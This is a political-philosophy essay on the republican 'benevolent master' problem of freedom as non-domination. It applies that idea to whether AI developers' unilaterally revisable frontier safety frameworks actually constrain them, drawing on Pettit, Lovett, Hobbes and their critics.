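# The benevolent master problem and AI safety commitments that developers can revise

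## What is the benevolent master problem?

The benevolent master problem is a puzzle in political philosophy about what it means to be free. It concerns a slave whose master is good-natured and never interferes, so on an ordinary day the slave works, rests and talks much as he chooses. But the law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he likes, and he could start whipping them tomorrow for no reason. Philosophers in the republican tradition say this slave is still unfree, because he can live this way only as long as his master is willing to let him.

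"Republican" here refers to a philosophy, not the US Republican Party. Republicans take political freedom to be independence from anyone else's uncontrolled power. Their main opponents equate freedom with non-interference, so that people are free to the extent that nobody gets in the way of their choices. The slave with a kind master is a hard case for this second view, which is natural and handles most cases well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, on the non-interference view, this slave has a good deal of freedom. He also has more of it than the slave of a brutal master, though most people would rather say that he is better off. The oddest result is that a slave becomes freer if he spends years learning to flatter his master and keep him in a good mood, because the master then interferes with him less.

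Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture made the non-interference view of freedom famous, objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin instead counted every option, wanted or unwanted, so that a choice is free when all the doors are open. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) adds a bouncer who can shut any of the open doors at his own discretion. People who walk through then do so with his permission. The bouncer has what Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, calls "standby" control, even if he never shuts a door.

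The two cases look alike. The prisoner adjusts his wishes to fit the walls, and the slave adjusts his manner to fit the master. Anyone who denies that the first is a route to freedom owes some explanation for accepting the second. (Critics of the republican view do have an answer, which is roughly that the slave's real trouble is the risk of future interference.)

### A short history of the idea

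Roman law treated freedom as a legal status that did not depend on how well a master behaved. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century textbook (trans. Moyle, 1913), begins the law of persons by dividing everyone into free people and slaves, and adds that "the condition of all slaves is one and the same". Masters had traditionally held the power of life and death over their slaves, but by Justinian's time that power had limits. The emperor Antoninus Pius had made killing one's own slave a punishable offence, and had ordered intolerably cruel masters to sell their slaves on fair terms. But slaves sold this way still had a master, and the emperor had begun his ruling by insisting that masters' powers "ought to continue undiminished".

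The same textbook, however, defines freedom as the natural power of doing what one pleases unless force or law prevents it, which sounds a lot like non-interference. The republican reading relies less on that definition than on the distinction Roman lawyers drew between people who were in someone else's power and people who were not.

In the seventeenth century, English writers applied the Roman contrast to kings. Algernon Sidney wrote that a man is a slave even if he "serves the best and gentlest man in the world", a line that Pettit (2002) quotes in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*. The same issue arose in the next century between Britain and its American colonies. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but at about the same time declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means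 to Be Free*, Pettit compares this to a boss who acts kindly while reminding everyone that he is the boss. The colonists objected to the power itself, so a low tax did not resolve their complaint. Joseph Priestley, the chemist and political writer, pointed out that a parliament able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last penny.

The Welsh minister Richard Price stated the problem most clearly in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777). He distinguished "a free government" from "a government under which freedom is enjoyed". People may enjoy liberty under a mild despot, he wrote, but only as an indulgence. Individuals "held under the power of masters, cannot be denominated free", however kindly the masters treat them, and he thought the same of communities. He argued that liberty becomes a kind of slavery when some human power can "invade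 or recall" it at pleasure.

Price also considered the case where the weaker party has a written guarantee. Suppose a community has its own free constitution, but another state is sovereign over it and can alter, suspend or overrule that constitution at its discretion. Price concluded that the constitution makes no difference to the community's freedom. This seems to be about as close as the old texts come to discussing promises that the promiser can take back.

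Price had a second, more practical worry. He didn't think anyone had perfectly reliable wisdom and goodness, and he believed that power tends to spoil those who get it. He conceded that if such people did exist, no amount of power would be too much for them.

*Liberty as Independence* (2025), by the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner, traces how the rival view that liberty is simply the absence of restraint had replaced this way of thinking by the early nineteenth century. Some historians credit the rise of commercial society. Skinner attributes the change to panic about democracy. The American and French revolutionaries had claimed liberty in the older sense, and British conservatives wanted a less radical definition. Skinner's research from the 1980s onward did much to recover the older idea, and Pettit turned it into a modern political theory, set out at full length in *Republicanism*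 (1997). Pettit calls this ideal freedom as non-domination.

The label is partly a modern convenience. Skinner points out that few of the early writers called themselves republicans and that they rarely spoke of non-domination. He prefers the term "liberty as independence".

### Interference, uncontrolled power and domination

An agent interferes with another person by worsening that person's options. Pettit counts three ways of doing this: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving the person about it. A shop manager who tells an assistant that she will lose her Saturday shifts if she joins a union has interfered with her choice, even if she joins anyway, because joining now carries a penalty. If she misses the union meeting because of a broken ankle, nobody has interfered with her.

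Uncontrolled power, which older writers call arbitrary power, is power that its holder may use at will, unchecked by the people it affects or by effective rules. Republican theorists disagree about which of those two checks matters. A bouncer who can turn away anyone, for any reason or none, has this kind of power over the people in the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Pettit's example of controlled power, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return them that evening, he frustrates her but is following her instructions, so she controls the power he has over her.

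Domination means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. Pettit's everyday example is an employee whose boss can fire her at will. The boss may be indulgent, and may even wish he didn't have this power, but she can do as she likes only while he remains well disposed towards her. She will probably act with that in mind. Swan (2003) stresses in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty* that people in this position hold themselves back and defer, so the powerful party hardly needs to interfere.

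Swan cautions against reading the definition too widely. Domination requires a position of power that someone could use to exploit another's vulnerability. Being physically able to hit the person standing next to you is not enough, or we would have to say that almost everyone dominates their neighbours. Domination also comes in degrees. For Pettit, it varies with, among other things, how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to interfere. A boss who would have to fight a lawsuit after every dismissal dominates his staff less than one who would not.

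Domination can occur without interference, as it does under the kindly master, and interference can occur without domination. A fair law interferes by restricting what people may do, but on the republican view it need not dominate anyone. Pettit considers domination without interference the worse of the two, and reads Skinner's 1998 book *Liberty before Liberalism* as treating them as equally bad. On both accounts, the kindly master's slave is unfree.

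How we define freedom affects what would help the slave. A theorist who defines it as non-interference can be satisfied with a gentler master. Republicans aim to make the master "less of a master", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, either by curbing his power or by reducing the slave's dependence on him.

### The promises of AI developers

Since 2023, a few technology companies have been in a position that can be compared to the master's. They are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies say that future models could pose catastrophic risks, meaning risks of severe harm on a very large scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the companies' policies and lists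 the dangers they mention most often. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or it might automate AI research and so lead to more dangerous models sooner.

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about such risks that a developer makes without being legally required to. The most detailed are frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer explains how it will assess catastrophic risks from its models and decide on safeguards. Most of them use thresholds. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections once a model has it. One threshold in OpenAI's framework is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model with this ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced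 the risk. For a higher level of capability, it also promises safeguards during development.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise their own frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the terms, the strongest of which was a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

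No law required companies to make these promises, but the statements collected at Seoul include a few reasons for making them. OpenAI's Anna Makanju and Microsoft's Brad Smith both stressed that the science was advancing quickly and that safety practices had to keep up. Some hoped that the public would get a clearer view of how companies handle danger. Others, including xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, hoped that shared standards would lay the groundwork for regulation. People speaking at a launch have reason to sound hopeful, so these statements are weak evidence of motive. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the promises, but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". California, for example, has since begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

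Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development. All twelve provide for their own revision. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and sends proposed changes through its internal decision process. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, reserves the right to raise its danger threshold after taking outside advice and getting approval from its own board.

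Developers have good reason to keep the right to revise their commitments. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly which capabilities would matter, and a framework that no one could amend would soon be useless. But a company can use the same right to strengthen a promise or to weaken it. Vague wording also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what they have been promised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

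### Does a revocable promise change anything?

Suppose a developer promises to hold back a dangerous model but may withdraw the promise without anyone else's consent. Does the promise change the public's position?

Suppose the kindly master nails a notice to his door saying that he will never whip anyone. On Price's reasoning this changes very little, since he can take the notice down whenever he likes. But it may still restrain him, because his neighbours have read it and would think worse of him for going back on it, and the slaves can now hold his own words against him. If the consequences of taking it down became serious enough, his restraint would no longer depend on his goodwill alone. How serious the consequences are for an AI developer that breaks a safety promise, and who can impose them, are largely empirical questions, and developers have now revised enough of their promises to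 provide some evidence.

The comparison is an analogy to be tested, and it does not equate life alongside AI companies with slavery. Republican writers have made that mistake before, calling everyone subject to another's power a slave. Skinner accepts that critics were right to attack this usage because it drastically understated the horror of chattel slavery. Laborde (2025) goes further in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*. She argues that the old talk of benevolent masters was oddly detached from how owners treated enslaved people, whom they bought, sold and killed at will, and that it may have helped to hide this treatment. She also objects to the tradition's suspicion of dependence as such, since everyone depends on other people. She thinks criticism should focus on power that is both lopsided and arbitrary.

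That narrower target is the relevant one for AI. A developer doesn't own anybody, and people can decline to use its products, but they would still be exposed to the risks, since a pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people who had never used one. It is unclear whether this exposure makes the developer anything like a master. Domination in Pettit's sense requires an agent with the power to interfere in other people's choices, and much of the danger from AI would come through accidents or through criminals whom the developer never meant to help.

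## When does a powerful party's restraint depend only on its own will?

If an AI developer has a master's kind of power over the public, and has so far kept a promise to hold back dangerous models, then on the republican view the public's freedom depends on whether anything besides the developer's own will keeps that promise in force. Republicans call power "arbitrary" or "uncontrolled" when it lacks a suitable check. They disagree about what counts as a suitable check, and this affects what they can say about a rule that the powerful party wrote for itself.

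### Three accounts of arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called an act of interference arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to track the interests of the person affected, as that person judges them. Christopher McMahon later summarised the definition without the word "forces", writing only that a government must track its citizens' interests. Pettit corrected him in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006), because someone could track other people's interests "fortuitously", without being forced to. A master who happens to want whatever his slaves want tracks their interests perfectly, but he is still their master because nothing forces him to track them.

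For Pettit, the interests that count in judging whether power is arbitrary are those people would readily state, which may differ from the ones an expert thinks they ought to have. So a master can't defend himself by claiming to know best. Pettit also holds that whether power is arbitrary is a factual question about the checks on it, and that people with opposed moral views could in principle settle it together. He compares non-arbitrary interference to the sailors keeping Ulysses tied to the mast on his own orders.

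When a private party interferes with someone, the relevant interests are that person's, while for a state they are the interests its citizens share. A company whose decisions affect millions of people at once doesn't fit either case very well.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit put the idea in terms of control. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson explains this version in a critical paper, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). One person controls another's power to interfere if the second can use it only on terms that the first imposes. Bob has the key to Andrea's drinks cupboard, and she controls how he uses it if he makes her wait because she told him to. On Simpson's account, Bob dominates her if he makes her wait the same length of time because she irritates him, or because he has decided that drink is bad for her.

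The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Pettit's move from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" as a clarification rather than a change of view, and his 2006 paper already connected the two. But read literally, the two definitions could lead to different conclusions. A conscientious regulator might force a company to serve people's interests while giving those people no say. That seems to satisfy the 1997 wording but not the 2012 wording.

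Frank Lovett, a political theorist at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks both versions ask for too much. In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), he argues for a purely procedural account, in which power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. To be reliable, a constraint must hold across a wide range of changes in circumstances. But it need not serve the weaker party's interests, and the weaker party need not have helped write it.

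The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes a thought experiment from Lovett. One group in a society holds most of the power and uses it as it likes. The weaker groups can't challenge its position, so they ask it only to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett uses the case to defend the view that this reform reduces domination, even though the rules remain unfair.

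He accepted the harsh implication that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, might have ceased to be domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules. It would still have been oppressive for other reasons. Many republicans side with Pettit here. One of their worries is that a powerful group can write the rules on its own, so that its members limit one another while everyone else has no input. Those rules constrain each official, but the group can still change them.

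### A company rule that everyone follows

Imagine a developer with an internal rule that nobody may release a model until the safety team has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. The company has followed this rule at every release for three years. Has it given up any uncontrolled power?

Pettit's accounts both imply that it hasn't. The rule may well track the public's interests, but nothing forces the company to keep it, and the public has no influence over it. Lovett puts a lot of weight on rules, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he too denies that self-regulation by the powerful even reduces domination. So the conclusion about the internal rule is the same on all three accounts, however faithfully the staff follow it.

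Lovett's and Pettit's views differ once an outsider enforces the rule. Suppose the company writes and publishes the rule itself, but a court can fine it for a breach. This is close to Lovett's case of the written privileges, and he should count it as an improvement. In later work he goes further and suggests that almost any public constraint on a powerful party might count. Pettit would first want to know what influence the public had over the rule's content. The disagreement has some practical importance because California has roughly this arrangement, requiring large developers to comply with frameworks they write themselves.

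A company's sincere belief in its own rule does not count as a check on its power. Pettit argues, in a passage from his 2012 book that Simpson quotes, that a person who thinks interference is wrong may still come to prefer it, out of weakness of will or malice, so only "external checks" contain domination. He makes an exception for inner constraints that disable a person, as a phobia does. A company's culture might conceivably be that strong, but a developer that publishes a procedure for amending its safety framework has clearly considered amending it.

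A company also differs from a single master in that one part of it can restrain another, as when a safety team with a real veto limits what the product team can do. However, Pettit counts companies as agents that can dominate people just as individuals can. For someone outside the company, the same agent holds both the veto and the power to abolish it, unless the company has given up that power.

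A voluntary restraint can still be worth something. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that the law need not defend people's liberties in every case, because social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to keep the rich and powerful from using some of their powers. If a developer keeps its testing rule because its largest customers would otherwise leave, those customers are an external check, though perhaps only a partial one. Judging how much the rule is worth would require looking beyond its wording to whatever deters the developer from breaking it.

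### Hobbes on releasing yourself

Thomas Hobbes, an opponent of the republicans, made a classic argument that self-made rules don't bind. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (online at Renascence Editions), he argues that a sovereign, meaning a king or a ruling assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. He reasons that the sovereign, who alone can make and repeal laws, can free himself from a troublesome law whenever he pleases. Someone who can be free whenever he pleases is free already, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

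Hobbes was content to conclude that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not bound by them. Republicans can accept most of his reasoning and treat it as grounds for complaint. *Taking the Self Out of Self-Rule*, a paper on personal autonomy, raises a similar puzzle about people who rule themselves. A ruler must have some power that the ruled lack, and it is hard to see how laws could bind someone who can unmake them.

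The argument is weakest where it moves from "can be free whenever he pleases" to "is free already". A law stays in force until someone repeals it, and repeal can take time and trouble. An assembly has to meet and vote, and its members may back down if a crowd gathers outside. So the argument works best where release is quick, easy and private. A company's board can often act quickly and in private, but how easy that is will depend on who is watching.

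Two other remarks in the chapter are relevant to long-standing promises. Hobbes held that a custom is law because the sovereign has stayed silent about it, not because it is old, and that it remains law only while he stays silent. He also thought that if a conqueror leaves a country's old laws in place, they become the conqueror's laws, because they now continue by his authority.

By Hobbes's reasoning, a five-year-old safety promise is no more secure than one made last week if the company could have ended it at any time. This is probably a little too strong, since people come to rely on old promises and get angrier when someone drops them. But he seems right that who first made a rule matters less than whose will keeps it going.

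### Resolutions, promises and laws

Hobbes's conclusion covers only people who are bound to themselves. If Maya resolves to give up smoking, she can drop the resolution tonight without wronging anyone else. If she promises her neighbour Tom a lift to the hospital on Friday, Tom can release her from the promise, but she can't release herself. Neither of them can waive the speed limit on the way there. Only the proper authority can change it, by a set procedure and for all drivers at once.

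A promise is stronger than a resolution because someone else holds the right to release you from it. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes laying down a right as giving up one's liberty to hinder another person. But Maya can still stay at home on Friday, and although Tom could fairly complain, he would have no lift. If they had signed a contract, a court might make her pay for his taxi. Without some such enforcement, a promise gives the weaker party better grounds for complaint but leaves him about as exposed as before. Maya may well feel obliged to turn up, but on Pettit's view her sense of obligation doesn't control her power, because it is only another inner motive.

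When a developer makes a pledge to "the public", no single person can play Tom's part and release the company, because nobody can waive a protection that belongs to other people too. If release required everyone's agreement, the company would never get it and would have to keep even a badly mistaken pledge forever, which hardly anyone would want.

A government could stand in for the public, since it has some claim to speak for its citizens. But the two governments behind the Seoul promises let the companies set their own risk thresholds, which is a much weaker check than Tom's right to say no.

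If nobody can act as the recipient of a developer's pledge, the developer decides for itself when its reasons for withdrawing are good enough. The pledge is then closer to a resolution announced in public. Announcing a resolution does help. If Maya tells her friends that she is quitting smoking, they can tease her when they catch her smoking, but they can't hold her to it.

A developer may also publish a framework and reserve the right to amend it. It has then promised to do certain things only until further notice, so it breaks no promise when it gives notice, and critics who accuse it of a breach are being unfair. A republican would object instead that people exposed to the risk were relying on a text the company was entitled to rewrite. Price said much the same of a community whose constitution another state could overrule.

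### Revisable and unilaterally revisable

Legislatures often amend laws, and most constitutions include a procedure for changing them. If a commitment could protect people only when nobody could revise it, laws wouldn't protect anyone. So the republican complaint must be about who decides on revisions and how, rather than about revision itself.

A landlord who wants more rent from a tenant with a fixed lease must get the tenant's agreement or wait until the lease ends. If he wants more from a lodger who stays by permission, he only has to tell the lodger. Both arrangements can be revised, but only the lodger's is unilaterally revisable, meaning that the party who made the commitment can change it without anyone else's consent.

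Requiring consent doesn't mean giving everyone affected a veto. In Pettit's theory of the state, as Simpson sets it out, each citizen can claim an equal share of influence over the government but no more, because anyone with more would dominate the rest.

Outsiders needn't approve every decision either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a good deal of discretion. This need not reduce anyone's freedom, so long as the bank remains answerable to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. A developer could also be free to update its tests and technical thresholds while someone else decided how much risk was acceptable.

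A company that tightens its safeguards without asking anyone uses the same power as one that loosens them, though few people will object to tightening. A rule could let developers strengthen their promises alone and require outside consent only to weaken them. But a single revision may tighten some parts and loosen others, so somebody would have to judge the overall effect.

Putting a rule into law doesn't guarantee that the people it affects have a say in changing it. White legislators under Jim Crow could follow the proper procedure and still amend the law with little or no input from the Black citizens who had to live under it.

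### A worked example

Suppose a developer pledges to pause training if a model reaches some dangerous capability, and a model then reaches it. Pausing might cost $10 million if no rival is close behind, or $2 billion if several are. The board may want to keep the pledge whatever the cost, or it may care only about money.

The table compares three arrangements, using invented figures. In the first, the board is free to decide alone. In the second, it is free to withdraw but would lose $200 million in business from angry customers. In the third, it needs the consent of an outside body, which refuses and can enforce its refusal.

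| Situation | Board decides alone | Withdrawal costs $200 million | Outside body refuses consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing is cheap and the board wants to keep the pledge | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Pausing is costly and the board wants to keep the pledge | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Pausing is cheap and the board doesn't want to keep the pledge | No pause | Pause | Pause |
| Pausing is costly and the board doesn't want to keep the pledge | No pause | No pause | Pause |

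When the board decides alone, the outcome depends entirely on what it wants. The cost of pausing matters only if it changes the board's mind, as a cost of $2 billion often might. The angry customers protect the public from an indifferent board as long as a pause costs less than $200 million. That protection fails when rivals are close and a pause costs more, which may be when people most need it. The consent requirement produces a pause whatever the board wants. The public then depends on the outside body, which might be lazy or corrupt, but no longer on the developer's goodwill.

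All the entries in the top two rows are the same. Someone who watched a well-meaning board for ten years couldn't tell from its conduct which of the three arrangements it was under.

Now suppose that an expert puts the chance of withdrawal at 1% a year. That figure combines two others, the chance that the board wants to withdraw and the chance that it succeeds if it wants to:

P(withdrawal) = P(board wants out) × P(withdrawal, given that the board wants out)

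A devoted board that can act alone might want to withdraw from its pledge in 1% of years and succeed every time, so its yearly chance of withdrawal is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A much less reliable board under strong outside checks might want to withdraw in half of all years and succeed in only 2% of those, which gives the same chance, 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If each year is independent, either board has about a 9.6% chance of withdrawing at least once in ten years. Someone who cares only about the risk of withdrawal should be indifferent between the two boards. A republican would prefer the unreliable one because it has far less power over the outcome. If the pledge held regardless of what the board wanted, its chance of success would be zero.

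Pettit defends this preference by distinguishing what an agent can do from what might merely happen. If a developer can withdraw its commitment at will, people should worry about the probability that it will do so, and worry more as that probability rises. They should also worry that they are in the developer's power, which is true however low the probability is. If no agent has such power yet but one might acquire it, people have only the probability to worry about. Critics doubt that there is ever anything to worry about beyond the probability.

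Even those critics have a practical reason to look at the second factor. It is usually easier to find out who must consent to a withdrawal than to estimate what a board will want in five years, which requires guessing who will sit on it and how much money will be at stake.

### The five-question test

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any safety commitment:

1. Who can change it? By Hobbes's reasoning, a commitment continues by the authority of whoever could end it now, even if someone else wrote it.
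2. Who outside the organisation must consent to a change? Without such a person, a pledge is closer to a resolution than to a promise. Consulting people, as Magic promises to do before raising its danger threshold, is not enough.
3. Who judges whether the organisation has complied? Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter can give a law a meaning contrary to the lawmaker's, and so become the lawmaker himself. A developer that alone decides whether its model has reached a threshold could escape its promise without changing a word of it.
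4. Who can enforce it? Pettit's external checks and Lovett's effective rules both require somebody who can prevent a breach or make it expensive.
5. Who can contest a change before it takes effect? People who can only complain afterwards have little control over the decision. They also need to hear about it in time, and here Lovett's demand for common knowledge helps.

The kindly master can change the notice on his door without anyone's consent, and he alone judges whether he has kept to it. Nobody can enforce it or refuse a change before it takes effect. A fixed lease restrains a landlord much more, because he and the tenant can change it only together, a court can judge and enforce it, and the tenant can refuse a new term before it applies to her.

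Most commitments by AI developers probably fall somewhere between these two. Turning the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can undo several good ones. Strict enforcement by a court doesn't help much if the company can rewrite the rule the week before. People will also weigh the questions differently depending on whose account they accept. Lovett's supporters should care most about who judges and who enforces, and Pettit's about who must consent and who can contest.

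### What past promises can tell us

History can help establish who had the power, but it can't settle whether unused power makes people unfree, which is a matter for argument. The text of a commitment often states who may change it, but may not show whether the stated procedure works in practice or how damaging a withdrawal would be.

If a company dropped a promise without any outsider's consent, that is strong evidence that its restraint depended only on its own will. It had the power to drop the promise, and probably had that power earlier too, unless its rules had changed in the meantime. Pettit holds that people who learn only afterwards that someone had power over them were less than fully free all along. On this view, a withdrawal today is also evidence that people were less than fully free during the years when the company kept its promise. The company may still have lost staff and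 customers over the withdrawal, and the decision wasn't necessarily a bad one.

An unbroken promise tells us little about whether the developer could have broken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what theorists call the robustness requirement, under which being left alone is no evidence that others lack the power to interfere. A developer may have kept a promise because its board is sincere or because the promise was easy to keep. A promise to pause may also be unbroken only because no model has yet reached the stated capability.

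The strongest evidence against the republican diagnosis would be a developer that wanted to withdraw from a safety commitment and could not. In the table, this case is the pause in the bottom right-hand corner. Such cases are hard to find, partly because boards seldom announce that they want to drop a safety commitment. A board that expects to fail may not try, and the only record of its wish to withdraw might then be a lawyer's memo.

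Retreats are also hard to interpret. When a company backs down after a protest, outsiders have to work out whether the protesters forced it to or only persuaded it. If it could have gone ahead but chose not to, the decision was still its own. Internal emails released in a lawsuit might show which happened. It would be easier to tell if a court or regulator had formally refused the change and the company had complied against its stated wishes.

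## Is someone with a kindly master really unfree?

Many philosophers who condemn slavery nonetheless reject the republican account of what is wrong with having a kind master. Some think the slave's real problem is the chance that his master will turn on him. Others think it is his inferior rank. Still others object that by republican standards nobody could be free. If these critics are right, an AI developer that could withdraw a safety commitment but hasn't may not be taking away anyone's freedom, and the public would need some other reason to object.

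### Probability and the gentle giant

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend modern versions of the non-interference view, and they think it can explain everything that worries republicans. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures freedom by the combinations of things a person can do, together or one after another. If a manager threatens to cut a shop assistant's Saturday shifts if she joins the union, she can still do either one, join or keep her shifts, but she has lost the combination of both. Similarly, a slave who must show deference to avoid a whipping has lost every combination in which he speaks his mind and stays unhurt.

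Carter and Kramer also rely on probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Carter and Ilkin Huseynli explain that people's freedom depends partly on how likely others are to stop them if they try something in the future. Slaves are less free because they run a greater risk of this than free people. Goldwater points out in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that Carter and Kramer accept that the slave's exposure to interference then depends on likelihood and contingent fact. A slave whose master was certain never to interfere would have lost very little freedom.

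Kramer thinks this is the right result. He imagines a gentle giant who could overpower anyone nearby but lives as a recluse and, in Simpson's summary, spends his time foraging and meditating. The neighbours don't flatter the giant or plan around him, and the chance that he will hurt them is practically nil. Kramer concludes that the giant barely reduces their freedom. Republicans seem committed to saying that he reduces it severely, which Kramer considers a distortion.

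Pettit answers that this makes freedom too easy to gain, since a slave could become free by flattering his master. In a 2011 article that Simpson quotes, Pettit denied that anyone becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful". He sees the same mistake in the idea that Hobbes's prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

The critics have a fairly good reply. Carter and Kramer count options whether or not anyone wants them, so a slave doesn't become freer by wanting less. Having to flatter his master also makes him less free, because he can't speak bluntly and stay safe. The critics must accept that a skilled flatterer is freer than a clumsy one, but he is still less free than someone who doesn't need to flatter.

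The remaining case is the giant, who wants no flattery. Pettit would say that the neighbours are in his power, and Kramer would ask what they lose by it. Simpson fears that the debate may end in a standoff over words, since the same person can be described in a way that sounds like a complaint ("She will not interfere, but she could") or in a way that sounds reassuring ("She could interfere, but she will not"). *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) offers a compromise, arguing that domination lowers the quality of people's freedom rather than the quantity. On this view, the giant's neighbours might have as much freedom as anyone else, but of a less valuable kind.

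Republicans care about probability. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that total protection is impossible. They want non-interference to be as likely as possible even if the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that hostility is. They suggest that people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power. This "eyeball test" is rough, but any standard short of total protection has to draw a line somewhere.

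Other republican attempts to distinguish free people from unfree ones have met objections. One proposal is that people are free to walk down the street if nobody could stab them there with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether prosecuting 70% of stabbings would be enough, and notes that some people would still get stabbed even if every stabbing were prosecuted.

### Could a crowd dominate everyone?

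Kramer argues that if freedom means not depending on other people's wills, nobody living under a legal system is free, because officials acting together could take away anyone's opportunities, if necessary by killing the person. Simpson uses a similar worry to argue that republican freedom is impossible.

Simpson begins with a slave who has three masters. None of them is strong enough to overpower him alone, but any two together could. In the first version, one master is keen to attack and the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave is safe only because both kind masters keep refusing, so Simpson thinks they plainly dominate him.

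In the second version, all three masters are kind, and two of them would have to change their minds before anything happened to the slave. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree by Pettit's own standards, because he would still be wise to stay on good terms with his masters and only their own attitudes restrain them. Pettit does not count such attitudes as a check.

In a more realistic example, a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "Untouchables", takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. If an angry Brahmin looks for help attacking him, his safety depends on the bystanders. Now imagine that all the villagers have sincerely rejected the caste system, and he pumps his water without thinking about them. Most of us would say he is now free. But only the villagers' beliefs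 have changed, and they could change again. Simpson concludes that if Pettit's principle is right, the man is still unfree, and so is everyone else who lives among other people, including presidents and generals.

Simpson thinks Pettit can't escape this objection by denying that a crowd has any power until it organises, because Pettit's theory relies on the power of loosely organised people. In that theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and citizens keep the state in check by being ready to resist it. No individual can carry out a revolution, so this power must belong to many people jointly. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer, and who have the power to save him even before anyone has linked arms. But he argues that if citizens jointly have the power to resist a government, they also have the power to attack any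 one citizen. If they have neither power, nobody keeps the state in check.

Lovett and Pettit reply by distinguishing kinds of group. Shoppers affect prices without trying to, while a corporation has procedures for making decisions in many kinds of situation. People who organise a boycott fall in between, because they act together deliberately but only for a limited purpose. Lovett and Pettit, like Simpson, call such a group a team, and they think citizens control the state as a team.

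Pettit develops the reply in *Domination and Subordination*, written for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026. He distinguishes bodies that make plans from teams that only follow them. A local council can work out a new response to almost any danger, while its lifeguards have set drills for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Citizens are more like the lifeguards, since they have established ways to vote, sue and protest but no joint plan for persecuting a particular neighbour. Drivers likewise cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a collective power to attack cyclists.

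Pettit would say that the three kind masters might combine, but that no existing agent can attack yet. He adds that agents don't have a power of interference unless they know they have the means to use it. For example, hostile racists in a café dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up. If none of them knows that the others are hostile, she is at risk of domination but not yet dominated.

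Pettit is more convincing about the drivers than about the village well. A mob doesn't need much of a plan, and villagers who remember earlier lynchings would know how to start one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the republican reply somewhat ad hoc and reports a later response in which Simpson argues that large or well-placed groups could still dominate people. Carter, who co-wrote the entry, is a party to the dispute, but the objection seems fair.

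Sean Ingham and Lovett propose another solution, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They ask whether anyone would act differently on learning for certain that a powerful person was harmless. In a traditional patriarchal society, news that a husband was benevolent might lead employers to offer his wife a job. The same news about a husband in San Francisco would change nothing, because people there already expect husbands not to interfere. Ingham and Lovett conclude that we can ignore the possibility that the San Francisco husband will start interfering, so his wife is free.

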